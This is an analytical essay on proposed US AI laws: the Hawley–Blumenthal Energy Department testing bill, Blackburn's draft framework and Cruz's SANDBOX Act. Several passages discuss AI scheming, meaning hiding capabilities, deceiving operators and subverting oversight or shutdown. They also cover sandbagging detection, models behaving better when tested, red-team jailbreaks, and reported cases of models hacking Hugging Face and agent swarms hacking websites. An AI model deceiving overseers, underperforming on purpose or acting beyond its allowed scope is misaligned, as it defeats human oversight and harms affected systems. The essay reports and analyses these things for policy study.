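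Biometric Update judged the fine high enough to hurt even the largest companies and to discourage them from treating it as a business expense. That seems doubtful at the minimum rate. A year of fines would total $365 million, which is less than 2% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, and it might gladly pay that to release a model before a rival. The lack of a maximum is what would deter such a company, since it can't know in advance how large the fine will be. But a firm with ten employees could be bankrupt within a week.

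The sponsors also don't specify whether the Secretary or a court sets the fine, or list factors to guide the decision, such as the company's size or the harm done. The penalty has no grace period and applies whether or not the violation was deliberate. A developer that believed its model had used 9.9 × 10^25 operations would owe at least a million dollars a day if the department's count came out slightly above the threshold.

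### From training run to release

Suppose the bill has become law and the program is running. Fernhill, an invented company, plans a model with two trillion parameters and ten trillion training tokens, which requires 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It starts training on January 5 and expects the run to take 120 days, at 10^24 operations a day.

Fernhill does not have to notify anyone before it starts. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI is enthusiastic about the bill but regrets that it does not require disclosure before training or before a company uses a model internally. MIRI argues that superintelligence could be dangerous even before anyone deploys it.

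MIRI is right that nothing happens automatically at this stage, but the Secretary may have more power than it suggests. A covered developer includes one "taking steps to initiate a training run", and the duty to answer requests does not depend on release. If the Secretary heard about the run in January and asked for details, Fernhill would probably have to supply them. Until April 15, the 101st day, its lawyers could argue that the system is not yet "advanced" because its training has not passed 10^26 operations. That argument would make the words about initiating a run nearly pointless, so a court might well reject it.

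Training ends on May 4. Fernhill's engineers begin using the model to write software, which does not count as deployment. The company also wants a few customers to try it. Because that counts as deployment, Fernhill must first be participating in the program and up to date on the Secretary's requests. It hands over the weights and the code. The department tests the model and reports that it is alarmingly good at breaking into computer networks. S. 2938 leaves Fernhill free to fix the problem, ignore it or cancel the launch.

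Now suppose the Secretary also asks for the training data, and Fernhill refuses from June 1 because a publisher's license forbids sharing it. Fernhill releases the model anyway on June 16, then delivers the data on the evening of June 30. It has violated the disclosure duty for 30 days, so it owes at least $30 million, and it would owe that even without the release. It has also violated the deployment ban for 15 days. If the government can fine the two violations separately, which is unclear, the minimum rises to $45 million.

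### Publishing the weights

A second invented company, Saltmarsh, trains a model of the same size on the same schedule as Fernhill but plans to publish the weights for anyone to download. It has the same duties before release as Fernhill. The bill uses the term "open-source", which many people reserve for models whose code and data are also public, but publishing the weights alone would plainly count as a release. Saltmarsh loses little by giving the department weights that it is about to publish. It may lose more by handing over its training data and code, which companies that publish weights often keep private.

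If Fernhill stops cooperating after release, it can end its violation of the deployment ban by switching off customers' access, but Saltmarsh cannot. Anyone who fine-tunes a copy of Saltmarsh's model may also have "substantially modified" an advanced system, and would then have to join the program. Publishing the result would count as deploying it. If the Secretary asked for the original training data, that person could not provide it, because Saltmarsh never published it. The bill has no exception for materials a developer does not have.

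The main objection from supporters of open models is that a rule like this suits large companies with legal departments and frightens off everyone who builds on published work. Ball argues more generally, in a draft statute of his own, that rules on how developers train and release models burden start-ups and open-source communities most, and he would apply transparency duties only to the largest developers. He was writing about state and local rules, but his concern also applies to a federal rule with a minimum penalty of a million dollars a day.

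The reply is that the bill does not forbid publishing weights, and that whoever can afford to train a model above 10^26 operations can afford to send the department a copy. Publication is also irreversible, so the government has the most to gain from examining a model before its weights are released. This reply is convincing for Saltmarsh but much less so for the firm that adapts Saltmarsh's model to medical records, because a firm can adapt a model without being able to afford to train one. Congress could fix this by setting a minimum amount of additional training compute for a modification to count as substantial. A separate rule could cover people who deliberately remove a model's safeguards, which takes very little compute.

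## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: what the Department of Energy would test and report

Section 5 of S. 2938 would create the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which developers would have to join before releasing a model above the threshold. The Secretary of Energy would have to set it up within 90 days of enactment and, within 360 days, send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, updated at least once a year after that. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

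The bill has no separate starting date, so its duties would apply from the day it became law, even though there might be no program to participate in for the first 90 days. Read literally, the bill would bar anyone from releasing a covered model until the department was ready. A court would probably excuse a developer who released one anyway, but the sponsors could have avoided the problem by delaying the duties until the program opened.

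### What counts as an adverse incident

The program's first task would be to test models and collect data on "the likelihood of adverse AI incidents for a given advanced AI system". In the text published by the U.S. Congress, an adverse AI incident is one that involves any of the following:

- a loss-of-control scenario
- a risk that a hostile country, a foreign terrorist group or some other enemy of the US government could use AI as a weapon
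- a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets"
- scheming behavior
- an attempt to carry out any of these

A "loss-of-control scenario" covers seven kinds of behavior, only the last of which requires harm. An AI system might act against its instructions or programming, break rules its operators have set, change its safety constraints without authorization, operate beyond its intended scope, pursue goals its makers did not intend, subvert oversight or shutdown, or behave unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

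OpenAI's models met this definition in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* calls the attack inadvertent and autonomous. But a chatbot also meets the definition by writing 300 words when its operator set a limit of 200. Models often fail in small ways like this, so the department would have to grade incidents by severity for its figures to be useful to Congress.

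The bill defines "scheming behavior" as behavior by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight or shutdown. Mistakes do not count, so testers would have to judge why a model did something as well as what it did. For example, a model that fails a hard chemistry question may lack the knowledge or may be hiding it. Testers could check by briefly training the model on similar questions. A sudden jump in its score would suggest that it already had the knowledge. The department could run this check itself because it could demand the model's weights.

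### What testers could measure in 2025 and 2026

The best guide to what the department would test is the work of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The center, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence by October 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These all fall under the bill's heading of weaponization, where testing is furthest along.

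FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes one such test. Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, worked with the center on 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and tested about 30 frontier models on them. The models got roughly half right, and the best model got about 67%. They usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

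A score like this measures what a model knows about chemistry, not uplift, which is how much closer a novice with the model would get to making a weapon. NIST's recommended practices for measuring uplift are still a draft, open for comment until February 22, 2027. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the severe-risk evaluations in a blueprint for federal AI rules rely on methods "that do not yet exist". That is too strong for chemistry and hacking, where evaluators have working tests. But there is no agreed way to turn a test score into the likelihood of an incident, which the bill calls for.

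Testers can measure scheming and loss of control in a limited way. They put a model in a situation where it could gain something by deceiving its operators or disabling a safeguard, and count how often it does. These tests can miss rare behavior. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, testers can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If customers give it 10 million similar tasks a day, that still allows for up to 30,000 daily failures. The real figure could be higher if the model can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then.

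The Energy Department has some relevant experience with critical infrastructure. According to the department, its Mjölnir testbed lets users attack an AI model and measure how easily it can be manipulated or made to leak information. The department built it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The testbed is for models that utilities might use to run power systems, which is different from testing whether a general-purpose model could help someone attack a power system.

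Laboratory tests before a model's release can't measure an erosion of civil liberties or labor markets. They can estimate which tasks the model performs as well as a paid worker, but its effect on jobs depends on how employers use it. The government would have to monitor these effects after release. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, wants lawmakers to combine testing before release with reporting of adverse events, so that the public can learn from what goes wrong. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines an adverse incident at length but doesn't require anyone to report one.

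### Secret tests, red teams and blind evaluation

The testing would be "standardized and classified". In standardized testing, officials give every model the same questions so that they can compare the results. Only people with security clearances may see classified tests. A tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a model's advice on building one would work, and much of that knowledge is secret. Publishing the questions that a model answered dangerously well would also show terrorists what to ask.

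Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to catch the testers' mistakes. Trump's June 2026 order on advanced models created a classified benchmark for hacking ability and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models meet it. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to check the result. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centers, which have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. Hawley and Blumenthal partly anticipated this problem, since their program would arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, though only "to the extent feasible".

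The program would also use red teams with expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors". Their methods would have to match or exceed the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that officials expect in the real world. This would test how strong the safeguards are. To find out what a model could do without them, testers need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers often give the Commerce center such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing without safeguards matters more for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards themselves.

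The sponsors do not define "blind model evaluations". They may mean that assessors would not know whose model they were grading, which would guard against favoritism, or that the model would face questions neither it nor its developer had seen. Models learn widely published tests during training, and their scores then overstate their ability. Scale AI kept its chemistry questions private for this reason. NIST took a similar approach in July 2026 with a platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Since "blind" has both meanings, the department should probably use both safeguards.

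After testing, the department would give the developer a formal report identifying the risks evaluated and the safety measures. The bill sets no date for this report and has no provision for sharing the classified parts with a company whose engineers lack clearances, so the department might have to tell a company that its model was dangerous without being able to say exactly why. Staff would also use the test data to recommend ways to contain risky models and plan for emergencies.

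The bill requires reports only to developers and to Congress, so the public might not see any of the evaluation results. Blumenthal said the program would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises". Publishing an unclassified summary of each evaluation would bring the bill closer to that goal.

### Nationalization as an option

The most disputed clause requires the program to develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". Reason found the clause ominous, while MIRI took it as a sign that the sponsors were serious about the danger.

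The clause only authorizes officials to write proposals, not to seize a company, buy its shares or direct its research. When President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress would therefore almost certainly have to pass another law before the government could nationalize an AI company, and the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners.

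The clause could still have some effect. An official document explaining how the government could take over an AI company might worry investors, and a later president might use it to argue for a takeover. But it would be strange to ask officials how to manage something that might escape human control and then forbid them to discuss public ownership. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told FedScoop that if Silicon Valley is right that AI could surpass human intelligence, Congress needs "to get serious about federal oversight". If he is right, officials should consider a wide range of options.

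The clause's trigger is more worrying than the word "nationalization", because it could be met well before most people would say that superintelligence was near. People usually use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability. The bill's definition requires only that a system "match or exceed" people across most domains or tasks, be able to work autonomously for long stretches toward broad objectives, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that might escape human control. It also covers AI that could easily be modified to do all this. The bill does not specify who would decide whether a system meets the definition.

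### The plan due on day 360

The Secretary's plan for permanent oversight would start with the test results, including any signs that models could copy themselves, make decisions autonomously or automate AI development. It would then propose continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud services, and rules based on the test results. It would also cover how the rules should adapt as developers get more capability from the same amount of computation, and whether Congress should create a new office or agency.

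If the program opened on day 90, the department would have only nine months to hire staff, design tests, examine models and write the plan. By comparison, Scale AI and the Commerce center took 20 months to publish their first benchmark after announcing their partnership in February 2025. The Energy Department would have to borrow existing tests, and even then the first plan would probably be based on little evidence. The yearly updates might be more useful.

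The program ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the bill's duties on developers have no end date. If the program lapsed, the law would still forbid releasing a covered model without participating in a program that no longer existed. The first 90 days have the same gap, and a court would probably resolve both the same way. The program could outlast the bill in another form, since Senator Marsha Blackburn later adopted it in her own AI framework.

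### Why the Department of Energy

The bill gives no reason for choosing the Department of Energy, but the department has clear advantages. It maintains the country's nuclear weapons, so it has secure buildings, staff with clearances and people who can recognize a dangerous answer. U.S. Congress' *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), a bill that expired without becoming law, counted more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the department's 17 national laboratories. It also described the laboratories' classified and unclassified supercomputers, which are relevant because testing a frontier model from its weights requires powerful hardware. The 2024 bill would have created an AI risk program at the department, whose scope included models deceiving their operators or acting against human intentions.

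Energy officials had already offered to do this work in 2023, when David Turk, then the deputy energy secretary, told Congress that the department could develop ways to assess and red-team AI models (Nextgov/FCW, *Energy officials say their agency can lead the federal approach*, 2023). Turk added that the department's laboratories also work for other agencies, including on biodefense, which partly addresses the concern that an energy agency would know little about biological weapons.

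The department also has a conflict of interest. It is using its supercomputers, data and AI in a project called the Genesis Mission. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents the project as a way to secure American technological leadership. An agency that promotes a technology may be too lenient when it evaluates it. The old Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974 largely for that reason. The part that promoted nuclear power later became part of the Department of Energy. The conflict would be milder under S. 2938 because the department would test and report without deciding whether a model could be released, but it would be serious if the department later ran a licensing system.

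The obvious alternative is the Commerce center, which had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. That month it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to NIST's existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements support testing in classified environments, and experts from across government can take part. The center therefore already has working relationships with developers and gets much of what the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would compel them to provide.

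But developers can refuse voluntary testing, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this leaves gaps if major companies decline. It also notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Testing is also voluntary under Trump's order, which asks developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the Energy Department no named role in the testing. The White House finalized the voluntary framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

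Commerce has a conflict of its own, because its center is the AI industry's main contact in government and part of the center's mission is to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The center may also be too small. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues that no existing federal institution has the flexibility, scale and technical depth for this work, and proposes giving Commerce a national laboratory for AI.

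In a September 2026 letter to congressional leaders, which Solender obtained, Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked into public websites and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Government staff also lead the Commerce center's evaluations, though they need the companies' consent, so the senators' objection is not a reason to prefer one agency over the other. The bill's larger contribution is to legally require companies to take part. Congress could do that and still split the work, with the national laboratories handling nuclear and other classified tests and the Commerce center doing the rest.

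Coyle points out that S. 2938 provides no money for the work. The department would have to find it in its existing budget or persuade Congress to appropriate more. The plan could recommend additional funding, but not until the program was supposed to be running. The 2024 bill from Romney's group would have authorized $50 million for its review office, and the Department of Energy AI Act would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, although for far more than risk testing. A lack of funding could also hurt developers, because a program with too few testers might delay releases.

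### What MIRI wanted added

MIRI's post about the bill, which gives its author's personal views, especially praises disclosure before deployment, the attention to catastrophic risks and superintelligence, and the requirement to plan for permanent oversight. It also praises the precedent, because the government would learn how to run mandatory evaluations and would establish that it can impose costs on AI developers, even small ones, when necessary.

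MIRI regrets that the bill has no international side. It argues that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so the permanent plan should have to explain how the United States could be sure that other countries were preventing or managing its development. That would probably take international agreements and ways to verify compliance. Adding this topic would be sensible and take little extra work, even though the evaluation program is for American companies. The plan already has to cover a great deal, and the Energy Department has worked for decades on verifying nuclear agreements.

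The post criticizes the lack of disclosure before training and internal use, but it also expects the permanent framework to cover models in development, which would partly address the problem. That framework could be years away. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and a company's own tests do not count as deployment under the bill. Requiring developers to notify the department before a training run above the threshold would fill much of the gap, and the Biden administration had already shown that such a requirement need not involve much paperwork.

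### From reporting to licensing

Coyle accepts that the bill would not give the department power to regulate AI developers, but he calls it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. He adds that the bill does not forbid the department from regulating.

His last point is weak because a federal agency needs authority from Congress to make binding rules, and the absence of a ban does not provide it. S. 2938 allows the Secretary to propose only one rule, a new definition of the models covered, and it could take effect only if Congress approved it. MacKenzie says the program is meant to produce empirical data to guide federal oversight, which is also the purpose stated in the bill.

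Coyle's prediction is better supported. The bill requires the plan to recommend "licensing requirements", along with standards and certification procedures. Read literally, this means the Secretary would have to propose some form of licensing even if every model tested proved harmless. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the senators had already made a licensing regime run by an independent body the first of five pillars in their 2023 AI framework. MIRI's author also expects the bill to lead to more regulation, and welcomes it.

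"Certain" is still too strong. Congress would have to pass a licensing law, and could ignore the Secretary's plan or let the program expire. If the tests showed that models were dangerous, licensing might be the right response, and Congress would at least have evidence to debate. The sponsors would have a better answer to Coyle if their bill let the Secretary recommend against further regulation when the results didn't support it.

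## Senator Blackburn's framework: Energy Department testing joined to preemption

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program in a much larger package, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She offered it as the national standard Trump had asked Congress for in December 2025. It would preempt some state AI laws and, in return, impose federal duties on AI companies covering child safety, creators' rights, liability and model testing. Blackburn published a five-page summary that December and a full draft in March 2026, and the two differ on both preemption and the companies' duties.

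### From summary to draft

Blackburn had opposed earlier attempts at preemption, which she called "AI amnesty". Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* (2026) describes her as a critic of proposals by Ted Cruz and others to limit state regulation without a federal law. That position allows preemption if Congress passes protections at the same time. She proposed that combination on December 19, 2025, in her office's press release *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and said she looked forward to introducing the bill "in the new year".

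On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn released the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The draft has 17 titles and 291 pages, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026). In the text from her office, "TRUMP" stands for "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance", and the rest of the acronym includes a pledge to end "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had worked on the draft with the White House and expected the negotiation to continue. Two days after the release, the White House published its own framework, which called for more preemption and lighter regulation than her draft did.

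### A number in March but not in December

The December summary from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, contains no compute threshold. It lists "Frontier AI Model" among the terms the bill would define but does not include the definition. It also mentions "large frontier developers" and "advanced AI systems" without explaining either. The testing program appears to come from S. 2938, but the summary does not show whether Blackburn kept that bill's compute threshold.

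The March draft no longer lists "frontier AI model" among its general definitions. Its testing duties apply to an "advanced artificial intelligence system", which section 601 defines, word for word as Hawley–Blumenthal does, as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.

Title VI would exempt a very capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations but cover a mediocre one trained with 2 × 10^26. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* instead says that regulators decide when a system exceeds "capability, scale or risk thresholds" and that capability triggers the evaluation. The title's heading, "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems", may have encouraged this reading, but the text doesn't support it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a definition based on capability, but it would take effect only if Congress passed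 a joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature.

In other parts of the draft, the Federal Trade Commission would set thresholds for some duties, such as more than $500 million in annual revenue or data on more than a million people. These thresholds don't limit Title VI, so a small firm that substantially modified a model above 10^26 operations would be no more exempt than under S. 2938.

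### What Blackburn copied and changed

Title VI reproduces almost all of the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, as a comparison with the text from U.S. Congress shows.

| Provision | S. 2938 | Blackburn's March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of Congress and purposes | Section 2 | Dropped |
| Definition of AI | Written out in the bill | Replaced with a reference to a 2020 law |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Copied |
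| Changing the threshold | Secretary proposes, Congress approves | Copied |
| Duties to participate and hand over materials | Section 4(a) | Copied |
| Ban on deployment without compliance | Section 4(b) | Copied |
| Fine of at least $1 million a day | Section 4(c) | Copied |
| Testing program, including options for nationalization | Section 5 | Copied |
| Plan for permanent oversight | Due on day 360 | Copied |
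| End of the program | After seven years, unless renewed | Copied |
| Start of the duties | On enactment | 180 days after enactment |

The new definition of AI makes little difference, since the 2020 law uses nearly the same words. Omitting the program's stated purposes could matter slightly more. Under section 2 of S. 2938, the program exists to give Congress empirical data for overseeing AI. A developer fighting a request for its training data could cite that purpose to argue that the data wasn't "necessary to carry out the program". Under Blackburn's draft, the developer would have to infer the purpose from the list of the program's activities.

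The most useful change in Blackburn's draft is the starting date. Under S. 2938, developers could be required to join a program before it existed. Blackburn's draft would give the Energy Department 90 days to open the program and developers another 90 days before they had to join. The draft makes an exception to its general effective date for provisions that set other dates, and a court would probably apply that exception to the order to open the program. On a very literal reading, the order would take effect only on day 180, three months after its own deadline.

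The delay would, however, let a developer publish a model's weights during the first six months without showing the department anything. The plan for permanent oversight would still be due on day 360, so the department would have only about half a year of compulsory testing to base it on.

Blackburn's draft also keeps the gaps in the text it copies. It doesn't define "participate", say how to count operations or fund the program, and it retains the puzzling phrase "interface engine". It also has no confidentiality rules for the program, which is the strangest gap because the draft contains suitable rules elsewhere. Title IX would write the Commerce Department's AI testing center into law and keep its work voluntary. Material that a company gave the center and designated confidential would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and only the company and the center could see it. A company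 required to give its weights to the Energy Department would get neither protection. Blackburn could fix this by copying a few lines from Title IX into the title on the Energy Department program.

The program would also have more force in this package than on its own. Under S. 2938, a developer can ignore an alarming test report. Title VII of Blackburn's draft, a version of a separate liability bill called the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue a developer for failing to warn them about a risk it knew of or should have foreseen. A government report describing that risk would be powerful evidence, but the plaintiff would first have to obtain the report, which could be difficult because the testing is classified.

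### What the states would lose

Under the December summary, frontier developers would write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports about their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The department would also set up a way for developers' employees to report critical safety incidents anonymously. In return, federal law would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, most obviously California's SB 53.

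Title VI of the March draft has no preemption clause, so California's SB 53 would survive except where it conflicted with federal law. There seems to be little conflict, because a company can publish safety information for California and also send its model to the Energy Department. Frontier developers would therefore face federal testing without relief from the state law.

The exchange on other subjects is also lopsided:

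- **Child safety:** Online platforms would have to take reasonable care to protect users under 17. Chatbot companies would verify users' ages and keep minors away from AI companions. State laws would give way only where they conflicted with these rules, and states could protect minors more strictly.
- **Creators' rights:** Training AI on copyrighted work without permission would no longer count as fair use, the exception that lets people use some copyrighted material without a license. People would also get a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. This would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not claims under existing state laws on replicas or under state statutes on sexual or election-related ones.
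- **Liability:** Injured people could sue AI developers in federal court, and Congress would repeal Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. The new liability rules would override state law only where the two conflicted.

Section 1701 narrows preemption further by providing that nothing in the act displaces "any generally applicable law", including common law (rules that judges develop through their decisions). State product liability law is largely common law, so section 1701, read literally, would protect even state liability rules that conflicted with Title VII. Developers might then have to comply with both.

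Charlie Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, finds very little agreement among experts on what "generally applicable" means in AI preemption proposals, beyond the idea that such a law does not single out AI. Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen, quoted by Duball in *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights*, expects section 1701 to preserve state rules on bias audits and automated decisions in places like Colorado, Illinois and New York. Those rules probably would survive, but some of them single out AI and so may not count as generally applicable. A better reason to expect them to survive is that the draft has no general clause displacing them.

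Blackburn's promise of "one federal rulebook" is therefore misleading. In most areas, companies would have to follow the federal rules in addition to the state ones. By contrast, the White House argues in its framework that states should not regulate AI development at all, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

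### The Foundation for American Innovation's objections

Dean Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, attacked the draft in detail in April in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). The paper calls the draft as a whole "a non-starter", though it supports writing the Commerce center into law and making foreign AI developers appoint an agent in the United States who can receive lawsuits.

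The foundation objects that the Energy Department would have 90 days and no new money to set up testing that the Commerce center already does. The complaint about money is fair, but the complaint about duplication is only partly fair, because the center can't test a model if its developer refuses. Still, the draft should explain how the department and the center would divide the work, especially since another section has the Energy and Commerce departments jointly running an AI testbed program.

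The foundation also argues that creating the Commerce center settled the debate in favor of voluntary testing and against an "FDA for AI models". But an executive branch decision doesn't settle what Congress should require. The comparison with the Food and Drug Administration is also loose, since the FDA decides whether a drug may be sold, and the Energy Department would have no such power over a model.

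Its best argument is that model weights could be stolen from the Energy Department, which has a poor record of keeping intruders out. The weights can represent billions of dollars of research and fit on a thumb drive. The foundation counts 159 successful intrusions at the department between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into the department's business networks in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, and in July 2025 foreign hackers breached a Kansas City site that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

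These examples don't show that the department would lose the weights. It could keep them on classified systems, which are much better protected than business networks, or test a model at the developer's site. But Blackburn's draft requires neither, and Congress should not pass Title VI without a security standard for the weights.

Leong told Duball that the same demand raises constitutional questions about the taking of property. She said no American regulator, even in pharmaceuticals or defense, has ever made companies surrender their "entire intellectual property" on demand in order to operate. Title VI is unusually broad, but drug companies already have to give the FDA their formulas and manufacturing methods. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticides, the Supreme Court held that a company that knowingly submits trade secrets as a condition of selling its product generally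 can't call the government's use of them a taking. Leong's argument would be stronger if officials used the material in ways the law had not told companies to expect. Such a dispute is more likely because the draft doesn't address confidentiality.

The foundation is right that the draft contradicts the White House on copyright. As Manatt explains, the administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful and wants the courts to decide. Blackburn would declare unlicensed training outside fair use. She would also make any AI output that "derives from" copyrighted work an infringement, which the foundation says would make virtually every major model illegal. A court might read "derives from" more narrowly, because copyright law already has a settled concept of a derivative work. But the licensing requirement would probably still cost frontier developers far more than the Energy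 Department's tests. Joining the two gives companies that could accept testing a strong reason to oppose the whole draft.

### Blackburn's answer, and what became of the draft

Blackburn did not reply to the foundation by name. Her closest response was an April 22 statement from her office, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026), which also lists the draft's many endorsers. In it, she argued that the draft "would accomplish the goals President Trump outlined in his framework". That claim is hard to defend on copyright, and it does not address the security of model weights, the missing funding or the overlap with the Commerce center. Her office also counted six objectives in the president's framework, whereas Manatt lists seven. Her list omits the preemption of burdensome state AI laws, although she repeated his call for "one rulebook".

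The public record does not show that Blackburn ever introduced the draft as a bill. Fox Rothschild mistakenly reported that she "introduced" it on March 18. The first page has the usual wording about a senator introducing a bill, but the spaces for the bill number and the committee are blank. Manatt correctly noted that she had not formally introduced it and thought it unlikely to advance in that form. Her office still called it a discussion draft on April 22.

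Other senators kept working on a similar exchange. In September 2026, Stan reported that Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models. The blocking power would go further than anything in Title VI.

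## The SANDBOX Act: waiving federal rules for AI companies

Ted Cruz introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (2025) (S. 2750) on September 10, 2025, nineteen days before Hawley introduced the bill on Energy Department testing. The name stands for "Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation". The act would let almost any company that makes or uses AI apply for relief from federal rules it already has to follow, whereas Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would give new duties to the developers of a few very large models. The idea comes from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016. More than 50 jurisdictions have since set up similar ones, according to *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (Nabil, 2025).

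### What a company could ask for

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would have a year to set up the program. Anyone under federal jurisdiction could apply if they had a business in the United States or planned to open one within 180 days of signing an agreement. A foreign company could therefore qualify through an American subsidiary.

Applicants could ask the government to waive or modify any "covered provision". Cruz takes the definition from the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn recent regulations, and adds guidance, bulletins and frequently asked questions. The definition includes rules that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write, but not statutes. Kraus (2026) notes in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* that the program also could not rescind state laws or take away consumers' existing rights to sue.

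The application would have to identify each rule and explain why the company needs relief from it. It would also have to describe at least one benefit, which could be to consumers, economic opportunity, jobs, AI innovation or "the operational efficiency of the business of the applicant", so a company could rely on saving itself money. The company would also have to explain how it would reduce the foreseeable risks and why the benefits outweigh them.

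The bill lists three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It defines economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer", which would include a house fire but probably not the loss of money from a bank account.

The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest American federation of labor unions, complained to Congress that these definitions leave out discrimination, lost wages, mental harm and dangers to workers. It is right about discrimination and wages. Its objections about mental harm and dangers to workers are weaker, because the definition covers a substantial adverse effect on the health of "a human", which includes workers and could include mental illness.

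Cruz's bill has no compute threshold and doesn't need one, because a company asks for relief from a rule that already applies to it. Hawley and Blumenthal have to specify which models are subject to new duties, and they do it by counting operations. Cruz's bill defines an AI product as anything that "uses or contains, in whole or in part" an AI system, so a hospital could seek a waiver for a scheduling tool trained on a laptop. The rule being waived doesn't have to mention AI. A company with driverless trucks could ask for relief from the rule that drivers put out warning triangles when they stop on a highway.

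### How the White House and the agencies would decide

OSTP would receive the applications, and the agency responsible for each rule would make the first decision on it.

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| OSTP sends a completed application to the agencies | 14 days |
| Each agency approves or denies relief from its own rules | 90 days, plus one possible 30-day extension |
| The company revises its plan, if an agency suggests safeguards | 60 days |
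| The agency reviews the revised plan | 60 days |
| OSTP decides an appeal against a denial | 60 days |
| OSTP gives a successful applicant a written agreement | 45 days |

An agency that denies a request would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why a partial approval or a revised plan wouldn't work. If an agency misses the deadline, OSTP would have to presume that the agency does not object, and OSTP "may proceed with the application".

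Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, describes this as automatically granting the waiver, which slightly overstates it. The word "may" leaves OSTP a choice, and no waiver takes effect until the company has signed an agreement with both the OSTP director and the head of the agency. But an understaffed agency could easily lose its say in the decision by missing a deadline. The bill doesn't specify what happens if the agency head refuses to sign.

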